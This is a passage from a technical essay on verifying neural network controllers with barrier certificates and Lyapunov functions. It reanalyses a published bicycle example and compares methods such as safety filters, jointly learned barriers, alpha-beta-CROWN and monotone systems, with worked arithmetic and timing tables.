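The bicycle shows why this matters. It is the only test for which the paper prints the numbers in B. Multiplied out, the matrix in the author's copy gives

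B = 0.722x₁² + 0.8472x₂² + 0.5694x₃² − 0.4306x₁x₂ − 0.4028x₁x₃ + 0.0278x₂x₃ − 1.

The following arithmetic is not from the paper. At x = (1.1, 0, 0), B is about −0.13. The second condition fails there because it requires B to be positive when the tilt exceeds the safe limit of π/3 ≈ 1.047. The ellipsoid B = 0 extends beyond the safe box in all three directions, reaching about 1.29, 1.13 and 1.40. A bicycle with tilt π/3, tilt rate 0.3 and straight handlebars has B ≈ −0.27, so it is well inside the barrier even though its tilt is about to exceed the safe limit. Even a controller that met the third condition could let the bicycle become unsafe in this way.

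The printed function also fails the third condition. At the point of greatest tilt on the ellipsoid, about (1.293, 0.321, 0.449), B depends to first order only on the tilt, with a slope of about 1.55. The tilt is growing there at a rate of x₂ = 0.321, so B rises at about 0.50. Steering can't change this, because the input acts on x₂ and x₃ but not directly on x₁. The missing constant a makes no difference for the same reason.

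Shrinking the ellipsoid until it fits inside the safe box would satisfy the second condition but not the third. The point of greatest tilt would move straight towards the origin, and x₂ would still be positive at its new position.

So the printed function is not a valid certificate for the printed problem. Yet Deshmukh and colleagues report that dReal proved it to be a control barrier function, and that Miyagi found a verified controller after 35 rounds. No controller could have passed with the printed B if dReal's search region included the point of greatest tilt. A misprint would explain the contradiction. The matrix isn't symmetric, though one would normally expect it to be in a formula of this kind, and the description also omits the value of a. The safe limits could be wrong instead. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* later used the same bicycle with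 a = 0.5 and limits of ±2, which would contain the ellipsoid, but B would still rise at the point of greatest tilt.

It is also possible that dReal searched only the safe box. With a = 0.5, the printed B meets the control barrier condition at every point of the ellipsoid inside that box, so such a search would have found no violation. The resulting proof would not establish safety, because trajectories could leave the box at points where B is still negative.

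The proof for the trained bicycle controller can't be reproduced from the published numbers, but this doesn't show that the controller was unsafe. Checking the first two conditions separately would have exposed the problem with the safe limits. This check would have taken little computation, since neither condition involves the network and B stays the same from round to round.

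## How does it compare with other ways of learning controllers with proofs?

Deshmukh and colleagues fix the barrier function first and then train a controller to satisfy it. Some researchers instead use a fixed barrier function to correct the controller while the system is running, and others learn the barrier function and the controller together. These approaches differ in how much the user has to supply and what a solver has to check.

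### Other uses of a fixed barrier function

In 2020, Yaghoubi, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan also trained neural controllers with a given barrier function. They used imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an existing controller. They also allowed for disturbances, which Deshmukh and colleagues left to future work. A network rarely copies perfectly, so imitating the controller well on the training states doesn't by itself prove anything about the states between them.

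Hengjun Zhao and four colleagues mention this work in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, along with a 2019 method by Cheng, Orosz and others that combines reinforcement learning with control based on a barrier function. The usual way to do this is with a safety filter. At every moment, the filter takes the input that the network proposes and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest input u that satisfies

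L_f B + L_g B · u ≤ −αB

where α is a positive constant. This is the looser barrier condition of Xu and colleagues. When there is only one input, this is a single linear inequality in u, so the correction takes a few arithmetic operations.

In the worked example, the controller u = tanh(d) failed verification with B = d² + 2dθ + 9θ² − 16. At d = −√2, θ = √2, it outputs u ≈ −0.89, which would make B rise at a rate of 20.1. B and L_f B are both zero there and L_g B is −16√2, so the inequality reduces to u ≥ 0. The filter changes the input to 0, and B stops rising. At d = 1, θ = 0, well inside the ellipse, the controller's output of 0.76 already satisfies the inequality, so the filter doesn't change it.

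With a filter, the safety proof concerns only B and the plant, so the network can be any size and the designer can retrain it without a new proof. But the filter needs the plant's equations and the current state at every step, and there must always be an allowed input that satisfies the inequality. The network may also come to depend on the filter, as in the CBF-RL experiment.

Cheng and colleagues also learn a model of the plant from data. They therefore don't need the exact model assumed in the 2019 paper, but their guarantee depends on how accurate the learned model is.

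### Learning the barrier function as well

All of these methods need someone to find a barrier function. Zhao and colleagues remove this step by training two networks at once, one for the controller and one for B. The user supplies the plant's equations, the initial and unsafe states, and a box that encloses them. For the car, they place a grid of 65,536 points in the box. They then use gradient descent to bring three penalties to zero:

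- max(0, B + ε₁) at initial states
- max(0, −B + ε₂) at unsafe states
- max(0, dB/dt + ε₃) at states where |B| ≤ ε₄

The constants ε₁ to ε₃ add a margin so that states between the grid points are more likely to satisfy the conditions too. The last penalty covers a thin band because grid points almost never lie exactly on B = 0. Both networks affect dB/dt, so training can remove a violation by changing the controller or moving the boundary, while the 2019 method can only change the controller. The 2019 method also has to simulate the closed loop to score each set of weights, whereas Zhao and colleagues only evaluate formulas at the grid points.

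Once the penalties reach zero, the solver iSAT3 checks all three barrier conditions, including the two that the 2019 loop assumes without checking. Like dReal, it works with intervals of possible values.

If the check fails, Zhao and colleagues increase the margins and continue training, instead of adding counterexamples. The first networks for the car, trained with ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ at zero, failed the check, but raising ε₃ to 0.01 was enough to pass. For the bicycle, they raised ε₃ to 0.35. Increasing the margins avoids the stall described earlier, but it makes training harder everywhere, while a counterexample targets the place where the condition fails.

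A large margin on dB/dt doesn't always help the solver. The rate dB/dt is the length of B's gradient times the speed of the state times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the state's velocity. If the gradient has length 1, the speed is 100 and the angle is 91°, dB/dt is about −1.7, but a 2° error in the gradient's direction could make it +1.7. Such errors matter because Zhao and colleagues give iSAT3 a piecewise linear approximation of the barrier network, with error bounds. For the two systems with three states, they therefore added a penalty on the cosine, which pushes the angle further above 90°.

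They found verified controllers for all three systems from the 2019 paper and for two others, a pendulum and a Duffing oscillator (a mass on a nonlinear spring). Every controller had one hidden layer of five neurons, and every barrier network had one hidden layer of ten. The learning times come from five runs per system, while the verification time is a single figure for the networks that passed.

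| System | States | Mean learning time (s) | Range over five runs (s) | Verification (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 26 | 15–65 | 8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 219 | 44–478 | 15 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 | 48–851 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 766 | 123–1,528 | 1,345 |
| Academic model | 3 | 891 | 241–2,522 | 6,071 |

Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing these times directly with those of the 2019 method, because in that method the user supplies the barrier function and only one network is trained. The 2019 times also seem to include the failed checks, while the iSAT3 times cover only the successful one. The table does show that learning B is feasible for systems this small, and that verification took far longer with three states than with two.

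In their bicycle proof, Zhao and colleagues let each state start anywhere within ±0.2, about twice the 2019 range. But their safe limits are also wider, at ±2, and since 2 radians is 115°, a bicycle lying on the ground would count as safe. Their simulated trajectories do approach the upright position, but the safety property they proved is much weaker than the one in the 2019 paper.

They also changed the form of the bicycle's controller. The network outputs a new quantity ũ, and the steering rate is u = ũ cos² x₃ − 20 cos x₃ sin x₃. With a = 0.5, substituting this into the equation for the tilt rate cancels the term with tan x₃ and leaves

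x₂′ = 30 sin x₁ + 15ũ cos x₁

which should be easier for a solver to handle.

### A safe controller can still drive badly

The penalties are based only on safety, so the first verified controller left the car far from the line. Zhao and colleagues first tried to improve it by increasing the safety margin ε₂ to 0.8. The car came closer but still settled more than 0.5 from the line.

They then added two penalties meant to encourage stability. One requires the state to be almost at rest at the target, where d and θ are both zero. The other requires it to keep moving everywhere except very close to the target. This stopped the car from settling in the wrong place, and in simulation it converged to the line. Shrinking the exempt region around the target made it converge faster but overshoot more. With some tuning, the network performed about as well as a standard linear controller (LQR) designed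 for a linear approximation of the car.

These penalties don't guarantee convergence. For example, the controller u = tanh(d) satisfies both requirements, because the state is at rest at the target and moves everywhere else in the box, but the car weaves around the line forever. iSAT3 also doesn't check the penalties.

Proving convergence requires a Lyapunov function. In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a neural Lyapunov function together with a linear controller. According to Li and colleagues, the convergence guarantee from this work is unsound because the method doesn't ensure that the target is a rest point. If the controller turns the car even slightly when the car is on the line and pointing along it, the car can't stay in that state, so it can't converge to it. A barrier certificate doesn't have this problem because it doesn't require the system to come to rest anywhere.

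Li and colleagues avoid the error by building the rest point into the controller. If N is the network, x* the target and u* the input that holds the system there, their controller is

u(x) = c · tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + arctanh(u*/c))

At x*, the two network terms cancel and the output equals u*. The output always stays between −c and c, so the controller satisfies an input limit, which the 2019 method doesn't enforce.

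Their Lyapunov function V is a second network. The verifier has to prove that V decreases wherever its value is between two levels, c₁ and c₂, and that trajectories with V ≤ c₂ can't leave the box being searched. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the smaller region V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. They don't check for decrease inside that smaller region because a learned V usually has small violations of the condition close to the target.

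This also proves safety. The states in the box with V ≤ c₂ form a forward invariant set, so a system that starts in the set can't reach any unsafe state outside it. The user doesn't have to specify initial or unsafe states, since training is meant to make the set as large as possible. But if the user needs safety from particular initial states, the set may not contain them.

### Faster ways to check

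Li and colleagues verified their controllers with α,β-CROWN, a tool originally developed to check neural networks. It uses linear bound propagation, which encloses a complicated function between two linear ones.

A small example shows the advantage of linear bounds over intervals. Suppose we want to prove that sin θ − θ/2 is never negative for θ between 0 and 1. With intervals, sin θ lies between 0 and 0.84 and θ/2 between 0 and 0.5, so we can conclude only that the difference is at least −0.5. Linear bounds take into account that both terms depend on the same θ. On this range, sin θ is at least 0.84θ, so the difference is at least 0.34θ, which is never negative.

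For a network, the verifier puts a line above and a line below every nonlinear step, then combines them from the output back to the input. If the input of a ReLU neuron ranges from −1 to 1, for example, (x + 1)/2 is an upper bound and 0 is a lower bound. Barrier conditions also contain products, because dB/dt multiplies a gradient by a velocity. If a and b are the smallest values of x and y, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives the linear bound

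xy ≥ bx + ay − ab.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that the tool handles the gradient by writing out the chain rule as extra steps and bounding them in the same way.

When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the region in two and tries again. This tightens the bounds because lines fit a curve better over a shorter range. In the sine example, the largest gap between the curve and the line falls from 0.060 to 0.021 after one split. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of regions at once, which accounts for much of the speed.

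Vertovec and colleagues use the same idea with triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents instead of boxes. They also check whether the bounds prove that the condition fails at some point in each region. If they do, the counterexample is real, so a training loop like the one from 2019 would not waste rounds on false counterexamples.

Li and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with dReal on trained controllers and their Lyapunov functions:

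| System | States | dReal (s) | α,β-CROWN (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 | 3.9 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 | 3.0 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 | 3.6 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 | 3.9 |
| Path tracking, larger input limit | 2 | 114 | 3.8 |
| Path tracking, smaller input limit | 2 | 142 | 3.7 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no result | 76,443 |

The newer method is about 30 to 10,000 times faster on two-state systems. But its running time rose from about 4 seconds for two states to 21 hours for four. It makes larger systems feasible, but the steep growth that Deshmukh and colleagues described remains.

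Anyone with queries written for dReal's Python interface can try α,β-CROWN by changing only the import line, because its interface is compatible.

### Has anyone verified a cart-pole controller?

Li and colleagues have verified a neural controller for the cart-pole, the system on which the 2019 method failed. They proved stability for a region around the target, and their proof includes the forward invariant set that a safety proof needs. However, they didn't start from a prescribed set of initial and unsafe states, so their problem was somewhat different from the 2019 paper's.

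They also tried a flying robot that moves in a vertical plane and has six states. They couldn't prove convergence for it, but they did prove that trajectories starting with V ≤ 0.2 keep V ≤ 0.2. The verifier only had to check that V decreases where it is between 0.2 and 0.2 + 10⁻⁵, and that trajectories can't leave through the sides of the box. This is essentially the barrier argument from the 2019 paper, applied to a trained controller for a system with twice as many states as any that Miyagi verified. The verification took 58 hours. For a flying robot with 12 states, they had no proof and relied on simulating more than a million trajectories.

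The cart-pole proof by Vertovec and colleagues covers only a barrier function. It shows that at every state inside the barrier, some force of at most 10 newtons satisfies the barrier condition. A safety filter could use this function, but a neural controller running on its own would still need a separate check.

Two of their test problems, the cart-pole and a system with two states, had control inputs. One took 6 seconds and the other 2,147. The slower one must be the cart-pole, because its run examined three million regions, while no other problem needed more than about 25,000. Their largest barrier network had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, far bigger than any controller in the 2019 paper.

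The cart-pole's safe set restricts only the cart's position, which must stay within 2 metres of the centre. The analysis covers pole angles up to 30°, but the conditions don't require trajectories to stay within that range. As written, they therefore don't rule out the pole tipping past 30°, where the check no longer applies. Li and colleagues check the sides of their box for this reason.

### When the system has helpful structure

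Alavi and colleagues handle thousands of states by using monotonicity rather than a faster general-purpose verifier. They divide the state space into boxes and require B, the plant and the controller to be monotone, so that raising a state never lowers the result. In the simplest version, they then check for each box that if B ≤ δ at the lowest corner, then B ≤ δ one time step after the highest corner.

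This covers every state x in the box. If B(x) ≤ δ, then B is at most δ at the lowest corner, since B can't be larger there. The implication then gives B ≤ δ one step after the highest corner, and B can't be larger one step after x. Checking the two corners therefore replaces searching the whole box. If the number of boxes doesn't grow with the number of states, the number of simulator queries grows only linearly.

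They can train a controller together with B this way without the plant's equations. They need only a simulator and the knowledge that the plant is monotone. For a network of 9,000 coupled oscillators, they obtained a certificate for safe control in 396 seconds on average.

The car doesn't fit these requirements. To return to the line, it must turn back more sharply as d increases, so a larger d leads to a smaller θ at the next step. The method also requires that increasing a state variable never turns an unsafe state into a safe one, but increasing d from −6 to 0 takes the car from unsafe to safe. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone system. That might make the method usable here, but it would add states.
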